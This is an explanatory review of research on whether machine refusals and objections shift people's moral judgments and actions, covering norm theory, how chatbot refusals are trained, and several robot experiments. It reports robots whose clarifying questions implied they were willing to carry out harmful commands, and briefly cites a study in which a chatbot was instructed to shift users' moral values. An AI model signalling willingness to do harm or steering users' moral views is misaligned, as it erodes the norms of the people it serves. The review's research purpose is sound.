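# Do machine refusals change what people think is right and wrong?

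## Refusals, moral norms and how a change in them is measured

A machine refuses when it declines all or part of a request, for any reason. Large language models are programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of human writing. Chatbots that run on them refuse requests every day, and roboticists have built robots that refuse spoken commands. Sometimes the machine gives a moral reason. People learn much of their sense of right and wrong from the approval and disapproval of those around them, and researchers in psychology, linguistics and robotics have begun to ask whether machine refusals can teach people about right and wrong in the same way.

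If someone asks a chatbot for a glowing review of a restaurant where they have never eaten, the chatbot could refuse by saying "I can't do that", "I'm not allowed to do that" or "that would be wrong". Only the last reply is a moral objection, meaning a statement that something is morally wrong. A chatbot can also make a moral objection without refusing, for example by calling the fake review dishonest and then writing it anyway.

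Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sort refusals by the reason the model gives: capacity, policy, ethics, or no reason at all (a "bare refusal"). The reason places responsibility on the machine if it is incapable, on whoever wrote the policy if it cites one, and on the person who asked if it cites ethics. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, draw up a similar list for robots. Before obeying, a robot should check whether it knows how to do the task, is physically able to, can do it right now, is obliged to by its role, and would violate a norm by doing it. A robot that reports which check failed leaves the person less to guess about why it refused.

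Without such a report, hearers guess. A user who has watched the chatbot write a dozen reviews knows that "I can't" doesn't describe its ability, so the user looks for a better explanation and may conclude that something is wrong with the request. Linguists call a message that an utterance conveys without stating it an implicature. "I'm not allowed" is more ambiguous, because the company may think fake reviews are immoral or may fear a lawsuit. A user who assumes the company fears a lawsuit learns nothing about right and wrong. A reply can also convey permission by accident. Jackson and Williams point out in *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots* that if someone orders a robot to break a woman's phone and the robot asks which woman's phone, it implies that it is willing to break one.

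### Four things a refusal might change

A refusal could have any of four effects on the user, and evidence of one does not establish the others.

| What might change | How a researcher could measure it |
|---|---|
| Personal moral judgment: what the person believes is right or wrong | "How acceptable is it to review a restaurant you have never visited?" |
| Perceived norm: what the person believes others do or approve of | "How many people do this?" and "How many would disapprove?" |
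| Belief about what the machine or its maker approves of | "How acceptable does the chatbot, or the company behind it, consider this?" |
| Behavior | Whether the person goes on to post a fake review |

Most experiments use a permissibility rating, in which participants rate on a scale how morally acceptable an act would be. The wording of the question determines which belief the rating measures. Jackson and Williams describe studies in which participants rated an act twice, once for their own view and once for the view they attributed to the robot. Without the second rating, a researcher cannot tell whether participants understood what the robot seemed to approve of but disagreed with it.

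The perceived norm needs to be divided further, and the standard distinctions come from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) uses child marriage as its example. A father may marry off a young daughter because he believes it is right. If that is why families do it, the practice is a moral rule. He may do it because he sees other families doing it, which is an empirical expectation. Or he may privately doubt the practice but think his neighbors believe he ought to follow it, which is a normative expectation. Bicchieri defines a social norm as a practice that people prefer to follow on condition that they hold both expectations about the people who matter to them. Drivers, by contrast, keep to the right because others do, and would do so whatever anyone thought about the morality of it.

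Surveys can separate these beliefs with ordinary questions. *Nurses’ Attitudes and Clinical Judgment on Skin Disinfection Before Subcutaneous Injection* reports a survey that asked nurses whether one should always disinfect the skin before an injection, whether most nurses around them think so, and whether most of them do it. A researcher could ask the same three questions about fake reviews before and after a refusal.

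Under Bicchieri's definition, a norm can rest on mistaken beliefs about other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a study in which every landlord interviewed would have rented to an unmarried couple, yet they guessed that only half of other landlords would. If a norm depends on such beliefs, a machine could weaken or strengthen it by changing only what people believe about others, without changing anyone's private convictions. Under a rival account by Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues, which the same entry covers, mistaken beliefs about others would not be enough for a norm. A significant share of the group must hold the relevant attitude themselves, and a significant share must know this. The same survey answers could therefore show that a refusal changed a norm under one account but not under the other.

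*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) draws a similar distinction in social psychology, between descriptive norms (what most people do) and injunctive norms (what most people approve or disapprove of). *Modelling social norms* notes that these correspond to Bicchieri's empirical and normative expectations. The two kinds of norm can conflict, and a refusal might make them do so. A chatbot's refusal to write a fake review suggests that people disapprove of fake reviews, but if the refusal is a stock answer, it also suggests that many people ask for them.

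Cialdini and colleagues add attention, which Bicchieri's scheme leaves out. They watched 139 people return to their cars in a hospital parking garage, where each found a handbill under the windshield wiper. The researchers had either cleaned the garage or strewn it with litter. On the way, each driver passed an accomplice who either just walked by or dropped a handbill on the floor. When the accomplice just walked by, 14% of drivers littered in the clean garage and 32% in the dirty one. When the accomplice littered, the figures were 6% and 54%. Seeing someone litter in a clean garage seems to have made people less likely to litter, presumably because it made them notice how clean the floor was. That drop was not significant by itself, but the widening of the gap between the clean and dirty garages was. A refusal could work in the same way. Someone who already thinks fake reviews are dishonest,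 but wasn't thinking about it, may stop when a chatbot refuses to help, without any change of belief. This effect would not show up in a study that measured only permissibility ratings.

### When one outcome moves and another doesn't

Perceived norms can change without personal attitudes changing, and the clearest example comes from a study that did not involve machines. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed 1,063 people five times around the US Supreme Court's June 2015 ruling for same-sex marriage. After the ruling, people thought that other Americans supported same-sex marriage more than before, but their own attitudes did not change. The researchers wrote in Behavioral Scientist (*The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*) that the increase in perceived support was twice the growth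 in personal support over the previous 15 years. In a controlled experiment by the same researchers, however, both perceived norms and personal attitudes changed when people were told that a favorable ruling was likely.

A court ruling might change what people think their neighbors believe because they trust the court to know which way opinion is going, or because they saw people celebrating the ruling. The 2022 ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion helps to distinguish these explanations, because much of the public reaction went against the court. In *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, Clark and colleagues conducted 5,489 panel interviews before the draft opinion leaked, after the leak and after the official release. Personal opinions on abortion again showed no direct effect, but perceived public support for abortion rose, against the direction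 of the ruling. The researchers attribute this rise to the heavy coverage of the opposition.

If that reading is right, people inferred the norm more from the crowd than from the authority. A refusal in a private chat involves no crowd, so there is reason to doubt that chatbots would change perceived norms as the 2015 ruling did. This reason is weak because none of these studies tested how people respond to a machine.

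### The person refused and the bystander

A robot in a shared room may refuse one person in front of several others. They all hear the same words, but the person refused didn't get what they wanted and may take a moral objection as an accusation. Bystanders aren't the target of the objection, so they might learn from it more readily. The person refused might instead think up reasons why the request was fine.

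The difference between being refused and watching a refusal matters for interpreting the evidence, because participants in the robot experiments are often bystanders who read or watch an exchange between a robot and somebody else. Jackson and Williams report that their robot's clarifying questions affected both the people in the conversation and outside observers, but those questions implied that the robot was willing to comply, and being refused is a different experience. A chatbot's user is usually alone with it, so nobody else sees the refusal unless the user shares the exchange.

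### Why people might listen to a machine

People seem to read approval or disapproval into a talking machine's refusal, as they would not with a locked door. In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass developed the "computers are social actors" hypothesis, which holds that people automatically apply the rules of human company to computers. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) lists the classic findings: users answered a computer's politeness with politeness, applied gender expectations to it, and favored a computer on their own team, even while denying that computers deserved such treatment. On this view, a few cues are enough to prompt these responses, among them language, interactivity and a job that a human used to do. According to *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Reeves and Nass explained this by arguing that for thousands of years only humans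 showed such behavior, so brains learned to respond to it.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original study and did not find the effect. Participants in the early 1990s used computers mostly to type documents, so any social behavior from one was new to them, and Heyselaar suspects that this novelty caused much of the original effect. It remains unclear whether a fluent chatbot is a new kind of thing or will become as ordinary as a word processor. In response to the replication, *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) asks which features, such as a name or a personality, make people treat a computer socially again.

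*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, which compares how people respond to artificial agents and to humans, finds that the wider evidence is mixed too. One rival theory it covers, the threshold model of social influence, predicts that automatic reactions are the same for both but that deliberate social responses are stronger when people believe they are dealing with a human. Judging whether an act is permissible looks more like a deliberate response. If the threshold model is right, people's politeness toward chatbots is weak evidence of whether they will take moral instruction from them.

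Being social is also different from having moral standing, but Jackson and Williams argue that people attribute both to language-capable robots. People already blame self-driving cars for bad decisions, but a car can't discuss its reasons. Kismet, an expressive robot head built at MIT, seems sociable but can hardly do anything to anyone. A robot that both acts and talks can correct people and object to what they propose, so people may come to treat it as a member of the community with some say in its norms. This is mostly an argument, and they concede that their experiments had no human comparison group, so the results can't show whether a person saying the same words would have had much more influence.

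### How a chatbot comes to refuse

To judge what a refusal reveals about the maker's values, a user would need to know where the refusal came from. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) traces the methods for producing refusals that developers had published by then. After its first stage of training, a language model continues text and has no particular tendency to refuse. Refusals come from a later stage, post-training, in which the developer trains the model on example requests paired with suitable answers, some of which are refusals.

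Ratings then refine the behavior. At Anthropic in 2022, human raters compared answers at each turn of a conversation and picked the more helpful or less harmful one. They had no detailed list of forbidden requests, so their choices implicitly defined "harmful". In the usual version of this method, a second model learns to predict the raters' choices, and training pushes the chatbot toward answers that the second model scores highly. Developers have also written rules down. Google DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot had 23 subcategories of them, and Anthropic drew up a "constitution", a set of principles that an AI system used instead of human raters to judge answers. OpenAI later had models check answers against yes-or-no statements, such as whether a reply contains threatening language, and combined the results into a training score.

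Some refusals come from outside the chatbot's model. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes safeguards inside the model from separate automated filters that keep text from reaching the user. A filter may return only an error message, as happened with about 2% of the harmful requests that Li and colleagues sent to 16 models.

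When a model refuses a request with "that would be wrong", the judgment may come from a sentence in a company's rulebook, the tastes of several dozen raters, or a tendency the model generalized from examples about something else. Dai and colleagues treat refusals as reflections of company policy, which is fair in the sense that the company is in charge. But a refusal to write fake restaurant reviews doesn't mean that someone at the company considered them and condemned them.

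### Two numbers for reading the experiments

Studies of moral judgment use different scales, so researchers convert their results to a standardized effect size. The most common one, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. Say that people who saw no refusal give the fake review an average permissibility rating of 3.5 out of 7, people who saw one give it 3.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5. Then

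$$d = \frac{3.5 - 3.0}{1.5} \approx 0.33$$

By a rough convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effect sizes between 0.735 and 1.576 from 53 people who talked with a chatbot instructed to shift their moral judgments. The study tested deliberate persuasion and involved no refusals.

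When the same people give ratings before and after, some researchers divide by the standard deviation of the individual *changes*, which is often smaller. If the changes in the example had a standard deviation of 0.75, the same average shift of half a point would give a *d* of 0.67 instead of 0.33. Two studies can therefore report very different effect sizes for the same shift on the scale.

An effect size describes how big a difference is. A Bayes factor describes how strongly the data favor one hypothesis over another, and is the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two. Suppose that 20 people see a refusal and then say whether the act now seems more or less acceptable to them. If refusals do nothing, each person is equally likely to give either answer. The rival hypothesis, fixed in advance, is that each person has a 70% chance of answering "less". If 15 of the 20 say "less", the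 probability of that result is about 17.9% under the rival hypothesis and 1.5% under no effect, so the Bayes factor is about 12 in favor of an effect. A skeptic who had put the odds at ten to one against an effect should now put them slightly in favor. If only 10 people had said "less", the probabilities would have been 3.1% under the rival hypothesis and 17.6% under no effect, and the data would have favored no effect by nearly 6 to 1.

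The main advantage of a Bayesian test is that it can support "no effect". When an ordinary significance test finds no significant difference, it remains unclear whether there was no effect or the study was too small to detect one. However, the Bayesian result depends on the rival hypothesis. If that hypothesis had been a 55% chance of "less" instead of 70%, the evenly split result would barely have distinguished it from "no effect". Briggs and colleagues used Bayesian tests this way to compare a blunt robot refusal with a gentle one. They found decisive evidence that observers' permissibility ratings depended on what the human had asked for and not on how the robot refused.

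## How a robot's answer to an immoral command changes observers' judgments

Much of the evidence on whether a robot's reply can change moral judgments comes from one research group, at the Colorado School of Mines. The group first studied robots that responded with a question to commands they should have refused. *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) gives the example of someone who tells a robot to punch Sean. Two people have that name, so the robot asks, "Would you like me to punch Sean McColl or Sean Bailey?" Like the question about which woman's phone to break, this one makes the robot sound willing to comply.

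### How a question can imply consent

*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2022) explains this implicature with two of the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation. Cooperative speakers ask only for relevant information, and for no more of it than they need. A robot that would refuse to punch either Sean doesn't need to know which one the person giving the command meant. A listener who assumes that the question has a point will therefore conclude that the robot would punch at least one of them.

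A later refusal does not fully undo this. If the person answers "Sean Bailey" and the robot then declines, it has objected to punching Sean Bailey but has not indicated whether it would have punched Sean McColl.

The robot asks a clarifying question because its software checks for forbidden actions only after the command has a single meaning. The software turns speech into text, works out the grammar and then looks for the people or objects that the words refer to. If it finds two candidates, it immediately asks which one is meant, so a robot that would never hit anyone can still ask whom to hit. Jackson and Williams found this fault in DIARC, which was, as far as they knew, the only robot control system that could both ask clarifying questions and reason about what it must not do.

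A chatbot could make the same mistake. If someone asks it for a threatening letter and it asks how long the letter should be, it sounds willing to write one, even if it then refuses.

A refusal can also imply something unintended. Suppose someone asks a robot to fetch a colleague's backpack so they can guess the password of the laptop inside. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues point out that if the robot says only that its arms are too weak, it may seem to have no objection to the break-in.

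### From written dialogues to a real robot

Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, tested whether people take a robot's clarifying question to mean it is willing to obey, and whether this affects their own moral judgment. They asked 47 online participants to imagine a robot with some basic ethical training in front of two computers, described as important laboratory equipment. Participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one of the computers, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible). They then imagined telling the robot to destroy "the computer" and hearing it ask which one they meant, and rated the permissibility again.

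The average permissibility rating rose from 2.38 to 3.83 after the exchange, with a Bayes factor of 1,069 in favor of an increase. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the average participant still leaned slightly toward "impermissible". The standard deviation also grew from 1.85 to 2.38, which suggests that the exchange changed some people's ratings a lot and other people's hardly at all. Participants also rated what the robot would consider permissible, and that average rose by about the same amount, from 3.13 to 4.62.

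This survey had no control group. People who answer the same question twice within a few minutes may assume that the researchers expect a different answer the second time. Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot*, therefore ran a similar survey with 60 new participants and gave about half of them a harmless version, in which the command was to inspect the computer. Participants who read the command to destroy a computer increased their ratings of how permissible that would be more than the other group did, with a Bayes factor of 106.8. Both groups answered twice and read a clarifying question, so neither of these can explain the difference. Guesses about what the researchers wanted might still explain part of it, since only one group had read anything relevant to the question.

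The 2019 study replaced the imagined robot with videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 meters tall. Jackson and Williams recruited 60 people online and analyzed the answers of 58, with 29 in each of two groups. Everyone first read that robots should behave ethically and should not, for example, damage people's property. They then watched Pepper tell a researcher that a colleague's experiment had been running all night on one of two computers, and rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer. In a second video, ten seconds long, the researcher told Pepper to inspect "the computer" in one group and to knock it over in the other. In both versions, Pepper asked whether the researcher meant the computer on the left or the one on the right. Participants then rated the action again.

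Before the second video, participants firmly considered the act impermissible, rating it roughly 2.2 on average. Afterward, ratings rose more in the group that had heard the command to knock over the computer. The difference between the groups was about one standard deviation, with a Bayes factor of 309.6 in favor of an effect. That is large by the usual convention, but with only 29 people per group, the plausible range is about 0.5 to 1.6. The difference is also measured in standard deviations of the *changes* in people's ratings rather than of the ratings themselves. For comparison, the rise of 1.45 points in the first survey was about 0.7 standard deviations of the ratings.

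Jackson and Williams also used the video study to check the second survey. They tested the range of effect sizes that the survey had made plausible against the hypothesis of no effect. The new data favored the survey-based prediction by about 2,100 to 1.

Participants' own judgments changed as much as their beliefs about the robot's view did, by about 1.03 standard deviations in each case. They may have taken the robot's apparent view as a guide to the right answer. But they rated their own view right after rating the robot's, so some may have just kept the two answers close together.

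Participants in the surveys imagined giving the command themselves, while those in the video study watched someone else give it. Ratings changed by similar amounts in both cases, and the data favored "no difference" by about 3 to 1. Jackson and Williams suggest that bystanders may be just as open to a robot's influence as the person talking to it. The evidence for this is thin, because imagining a command is not the same as giving one, and the studies also differed in the act (destroying a computer or knocking one over) and in how vividly they presented the robot.

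### Was it the robot or the human?

Unlike the control group, participants who saw the "knock over" video heard a person ask for a computer to be knocked over and a robot ask which one. Either the request or the robot's question could have raised the ratings. A researcher who calmly gives such an order in a laboratory presumably has a reason for it, and viewers might have trusted the researcher regardless of what Pepper said. Jackson and Williams acknowledge this possibility and add that repetition might have made the idea of knocking over a computer less shocking.

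A third group could have watched a video that stopped after the researcher gave the order and before Pepper answered. If their ratings had risen as much as those of people who heard Pepper's question, that would have shown that the question had no effect of its own.

The surveys give some reason to doubt that the human's command fully explains the rise in ratings. Ratings rose about as much in the survey as in the video study, even though survey participants imagined giving the order themselves and so could not learn from someone else's order that the act was acceptable. This argument isn't conclusive, because people who imagine giving a strange order may also imagine a good reason for it.

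### A robot that checks before it asks

Jackson and Williams then corrected the fault in DIARC. Their algorithm takes every possible meaning of an ambiguous command and simulates it in a copy of the robot's model of the world. For each meaning, it checks whether the action or anything it leads to is on a list of forbidden actions and states. It also checks whether the robot would be able to carry the action out. The reply depends on how many meanings pass:

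- If two or more pass, the robot asks which of those the person meant and leaves the others out of the question.
- If exactly one passes, the robot says that it assumes the person meant that one, and starts work.
- If none passes, the robot explains why it cannot do any of them.

For example, suppose a robot has a plastic vase and a fragile vase in front of it, and a rule forbids it to pick up the fragile one. If someone says "get the vase", the robot says it will get the plastic vase, explains why it can't get the other, and sets off. If someone tells it to destroy "the notebook" and there are two, it refuses to destroy either one. The algorithm checks a list of prohibitions that people have given the robot and does not work out for itself what is wrong. The improvement is that it checks the list before the robot speaks.

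Assuming the innocent meaning saves time when people mean well, but the robot may guess wrong. For example, the person might have meant a third vase that the robot could not see. Jackson and Williams accept this risk because the robot has already checked that the action it thinks the person meant is permissible, and they suggest asking for confirmation where a mistake would be serious.

In a test of the algorithm, 80 online participants each watched one of two videos. In both, a person arrives at an office, learns from Pepper that nobody else is in yet, decides that this deserves a bonus, and asks Pepper to steal the cash box. In one video, Pepper has the old software and asks which of two cash boxes the person means, the green one or the red one. In the other, it has the new software and replies, "I cannot steal the green cash box because 'steal' is forbidden action", and gives the same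 reason for the red one. Participants then rated how permissible it would be for the robot to comply.

Those who heard the refusal rated compliance as less permissible than those who heard the question did, with a Bayes factor of 18.7. Both groups had heard the same human command, so the command cannot explain the difference, although it might in the 2019 study. This study gives the best evidence in the series that a robot's own words affect how observers judge an act.

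The evidence is weaker than in the 2019 study, however. The Bayes factor of 18.7 comes from a one-sided test, which considers only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test, like the one in the 2019 study, would have given a figure about half as large. There was much stronger evidence (a Bayes factor of about 12,900) for a difference in what participants thought the *robot* would consider permissible. They clearly understood what Pepper seemed to approve of, but it is less certain how far they adopted its view.

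The video with the question also stopped early. With the old software, Pepper would have refused once the person had chosen a box, so the experiment compared a complete refusal with only the first half of a clumsier one. Jackson and Williams concede that showing the whole exchange might have narrowed the gap between the groups, but they doubt that it would have closed it. They argue that viewers would still have been briefly misled, and that refusing to steal one particular box is not the same as refusing to steal in general.

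Pepper's refusal used the word "forbidden", which is as ambiguous as "I'm not allowed". Viewers could have taken the rule as a moral one or as an ordinary restriction on office robots. The finding therefore concerns a refusal that cites a prohibition, and Pepper might have had more or less influence if it had said "that would be wrong".

### The missing baseline

Jackson and Williams conclude that the refusal reinforced the norm against stealing "or at least avoided weakening" it. Only reinforcement would mean that a robot's refusal changes people's moral views, since a refusal that merely avoids weakening a norm leaves those views as they were.

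The experiment cannot distinguish the two because every participant saw Pepper reply. It lacks a third group whose video ends right after the request to steal the cash box. The following table shows what such a group could reveal, using invented average ratings on a scale from 0 (impermissible) to 100 (permissible).

| What participants see | If only the question has an effect | If only the refusal has an effect | If both have an effect |
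|---|---|---|---|
| Request, then Pepper's question | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Request, then Pepper's refusal | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Request only | 20 | 30 | 25 |

The study collected data only for the first two rows, which are the same in every column. In the first column of ratings, the question makes stealing seem more acceptable and the refusal has no effect. In the second, the refusal makes stealing seem less acceptable and the question has no effect. In the third, the question moves the average rating 5 points toward acceptable, and the refusal moves it 5 points toward unacceptable.

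If people who saw only the request gave an average rating of 10, even the refusal would have made stealing seem more acceptable, though less so than the question did. That could happen if any discussion of the theft made it seem like something a reasonable person might consider.

Separating the effect of the human's request from the effect of Pepper's reply requires a group that hears only the request. Ratings before and after the exchange, as in the 2019 study, would have shown how much each group's ratings changed, but not how much of the change was due to the request.

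If the refusal accounts for only half of the difference between the two groups, an experiment would need about four times as many participants per group to detect its effect. A fair test of whether refusals strengthen norms would also need an act that people disagree about. When nearly everyone already rates an act close to "completely impermissible", as participants did in the 2019 study before the command, ratings have almost no room to fall. An experiment with such an act can hardly detect that a robot has strengthened a norm, although it can easily detect weakening.

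### A rebuke and a milder objection

The same group also tested whether it matters how strongly a robot objects. In *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019), Jackson, Wen and Williams showed 58 online participants videos in which Pepper teaches two students the board game Battleship. When one student leaves to take a phone call, the other asks Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money.

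Pepper disapproves either mildly, by asking "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or harshly, by saying "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" The researchers chose the two replies to differ in face threat, the damage that a remark does to the hearer's self-image or sense of freedom. Each participant watched all four combinations of request and reply, in varying order, and after each one rated how permissible it would be for the robot to comply.

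The researchers had expected the rebuke to lower permissibility ratings, but it made no meaningful difference. Overwhelming evidence showed that participants considered looking in the wallet much less permissible than giving a hint. The evidence that the robot's reply did not matter was more modest. A model in which ratings depended only on the request predicted the data about five times better than one that also included the reply.

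This seems to conflict with the earlier studies, in which a single question from a robot changed people's ratings. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the replies about the wallet and the hint had no such effect because neither implied that the robot was willing to comply. Pepper's mild reply is phrased as a question, but it expresses disapproval, as the rebuke does, and doesn't ask for information the robot would need to act.

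If that explanation is right, a robot changes judgments when it seems willing to do something wrong, and how it refuses makes little difference. But the data fit equally well with the possibility that both replies lowered the ratings by the same amount, because disapproval has an effect and harshness doesn't add to it. The study cannot show whether disapproval had any effect, because no participant saw Pepper respond without disapproving.

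The design may also have hidden a real difference between the replies. Someone who has already heard Pepper call it wrong to look in a wallet will probably remember this when the same request comes up again with the milder reply. People also like to be consistent, so they may give the same request the same rating twice. Varying the order spreads these influences evenly over the videos but does not remove them. Comparing only the first video each participant saw would avoid them, but would leave only about 15 people for each combination.

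Jackson and colleagues did have something like the missing baseline from earlier, unpublished experiments, in which people rated the two requests without seeing the robot respond. Most condemned looking in the wallet, but their ratings of the hint were spread almost evenly from "impermissible" to "permissible". They do not compare these ratings with those given after Pepper objected. The hint would suit such a comparison well because an objection could shift opinion a long way in either direction.

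The replies did affect what people thought of the robot. When Pepper rebuked the student for requesting a hint, participants found it too harsh and liked it less than before (Bayes factor 96.4). When it rebuked the student for asking about the wallet, they thought the harshness about right, and its likeability did not clearly drop. The mild question did not clearly make the robot less likeable in either case. In this experiment, then, a stern answer to a trivial request made people like the robot less but had no measurable effect on their moral judgment. Later work, including a 200-participant online replication by Mott, Smith and colleagues (2025), has examined in more detail how robots should word such objections.

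### Changed morals or changed facts?

A person's permissibility rating can change even if their moral beliefs don't. Suppose a participant believes that nobody should destroy important laboratory equipment, then hears a robot with ethical training ask which of two computers it should destroy. The participant might reasonably conclude that the computers are scrap. Destroying them would then seem more acceptable, though the participant still opposes destroying important equipment.

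Jackson and Williams raised this possibility in 2018 and again in 2019. They also suggested that participants might assume the robot's maker had a good reason for letting it destroy computers. The materials made such inferences reasonable. Survey participants knew that the robot had been through ethical training, which gave them grounds to trust its judgment about these computers. In the 2019 video, Pepper pointed to one computer as the one running the experiment, and nobody mentioned what the other was for.

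Jackson and Williams considered a related objection, that knocking over a computer is not always wrong because the computer might already be broken. They answered that participants had clearly judged the act impermissible at the start. This shows that participants did not begin with the idea that the computers were worthless, but they may still have got it from the exchange, as the rival reading proposes.

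The cash-box study is less open to this reading. The word "steal" already implies that the act is wrong, the person in the video gives a selfish reason for it, and it is harder to think of a fact about the cash boxes that would make stealing them acceptable. A participant might still have decided from Pepper's question that the person and the robot were joking with each other.

Researchers could separate the two readings by asking participants after the exchange how valuable they think the computers are, and how acceptable it would be to destroy different computers in another laboratory. If the robot has weakened a norm, destroying those computers should seem more acceptable too. Participants' judgment of the other laboratory should stay the same if they have only learned something about two particular machines.

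The distinction may make little practical difference to the people in the room, since someone who wrongly believes that a computer is scrap may wreck it just as readily as someone who no longer minds wrecking valuable ones. It makes a large difference to a society's norms, because a mistaken belief about two computers doesn't affect what people think about property in general. Jackson and Williams claim only that robots weaken how people apply norms "within the current context", which is compatible with both readings.

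Another limit is that the permissibility ratings in all five studies concerned only what the robot may do. Someone who hears Pepper call stealing forbidden may learn just a rule for robots, much as a customer who hears a cashier say that staff may not accept tips learns a rule for staff and thinks no worse of tipping elsewhere. The studies did not test whether hearing the robot's answer changes how people would judge a human who took the cash box, and they did not measure perceived norms.

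### Have others found the same?

The clarification studies support one another. Jackson and Williams used new participants each time, moved from text to video, and added the cash-box study, which had a different act and a better comparison. But all five studies, including the one about tact, come from the same laboratory. Their 303 participants were all in the United States and recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and none of them met a robot.

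Part of the reason is ethical. Jackson and Williams explain that they could not require participants to ask a robot for something the participants believed to be immoral. A researcher can get around this by having an accomplice make the request while the participant watches. The participant would then see a real robot, but would still not experience being refused.

Jackson wrote in *Toward Morally Sensitive Robotic Communication* (2019) that the group was designing experiments on refusals and reprimands in which participants would interact with robots directly. Jackson's 2022 doctoral dissertation, *Agency and Influence*, brings the group's work together, but its clarification experiments still use text and video. In 2025, Hanson and colleagues still cited the 2018 and 2019 studies as the evidence that robots can weaken moral norms. Their own experiment asked 97 people which refusals they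 preferred and did not measure changes in permissibility ratings. No one seems to have published a repeat of the clarification experiment in which participants interact with a robot in person.

It is hard to predict what an experiment with a physical robot would find. A robot that stands next to people and could really knock over the computer might influence them more than a robot on a screen. But people in a real laboratory can see whether the computer is in use and ask the researcher what the order was for, so they would have less need to rely on the robot to judge whether the act was acceptable.

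It is unclear how long any influence would last. Participants in every study gave their ratings right after the exchange, and the first survey took about four minutes on average. Jackson's open questions include whether a robot's influence persists after people leave the room and whether it depends on how many others are present.

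## Whether machine objections change what people do

The people who rated Pepper's replies never had to act on their ratings. Someone can agree that stealing is wrong and still take the cash box, or see nothing wrong with an order and still withdraw it because a robot objects. To study what people do, some researchers had a robot protest a participant's command. Others had a robot give moral advice just before participants could cheat for money.

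### A robot pleads for its tower

Briggs and Scheutz (2014), in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, asked students to command a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to knock down three towers of aluminum cans, one blue, one yellow and one red. The robot had to topple only one tower to complete the task, but the students were told that more would be better, because the researchers wanted to test the robot's abilities. Before the task began, the experimenter left the room on a pretext. The robot then put the last can on the red tower, raised its arms in triumph and told the student that it was very proud of the tower, which had taken a long time to build.

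In the first experiment, the robot obeyed every command from ten of the 20 students. It objected when the other ten ordered it to knock down the red tower. It answered the first order with "Look, I just built the red tower!" and the second with "But I worked really hard on it!" At the third, it said "Please, no!", knelt, put its head in its hand and made sobbing noises. At the fourth, it gave in and walked slowly toward the tower with its head down. An experimenter in another room was secretly controlling it. The robot refused the first three orders by appealing to its effort and distress, but it never said that knocking down the tower would be wrong.

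All ten students whose robot obeyed without protest had it knock down the red tower. Of the ten whose robot protested, six had it knock down the tower and four left the tower standing. Eight of these ten sent the robot to a different tower after it protested, although some later returned to the red one. The other two had saved the red tower for last, so they had no other tower to switch to. Students whose robot protested also felt less comfortable giving the order, with an average rating of 5.0 on a nine-point scale, compared with 8.5 for the others.

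Four people out of ten is thin evidence. Briggs and Scheutz report a p-value of .043, the probability of a result this lopsided if the protest had no effect, but they used a one-sided test. A two-sided test would have given about .087, above the usual limit of .05. If one more person had knocked the tower down, even the one-sided p-value would have been above .05.

Later groups make chance a less likely explanation. Briggs and Scheutz repeated the protest with 13 more students, and seven or eight spared the tower (the paper's results and discussion sections give different counts). Another 14 students commanded a second Nao that had watched the first one build the tower and protested on its behalf ("But Nao-7 worked really hard on it!"). Seven of these students spared the tower.

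*Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, a follow-up by Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, tested whether the protesting robot needs to look human to change what people do. The robot that spoke up for the builder was either a humanoid Nao or a low, wheeled iRobot Create. Nine of 13 students toppled the tower despite the Nao's protest, and 11 of 14 despite the Create's. The difference could easily be chance, but groups this small would also miss a fairly large effect of appearance.

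Of the 64 people who met a protesting robot, 25 or 26 spared the tower, compared with none of the ten who met an obedient one. However, the researchers never added people to that group of ten, and they did not randomly assign people between it and the later groups.

### Pity, surprise or a moral norm?

The simplest explanation is pity. In the follow-up, five of the six people who explained why they had spared the tower mentioned guilt, unease or the robot's distress. One wrote, "I felt too guilty having it knock down the red tower." But in the original experiments, students who spared the tower did not report significantly more discomfort than students who went ahead, so many people evidently felt bad and still gave the order.

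Surprise probably explains some of the hesitation. The briefing sheet listed four commands that the robot understood and gave no hint that it might argue. Some students tried to bargain with it, and one offered to help it rebuild the tower. Surprise could explain why some students switched to another tower and came back later. It doesn't explain as well why others left the tower standing until the end, since they had had time to think by then.

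A moral norm against destroying what someone else has made could also explain the results. It would explain why people responded about as strongly when the robot defended another robot's work as when it defended its own. But the robot sobbed in both versions, so pity could explain this too. The ten students with an obedient robot had also watched it finish the tower and heard it ask them to be careful around it. If a norm was at work, knowing these facts wasn't enough to activate it. The protest may have drawn attention to the norm at the right moment, as the littering accomplice seems to have done in the parking garage.

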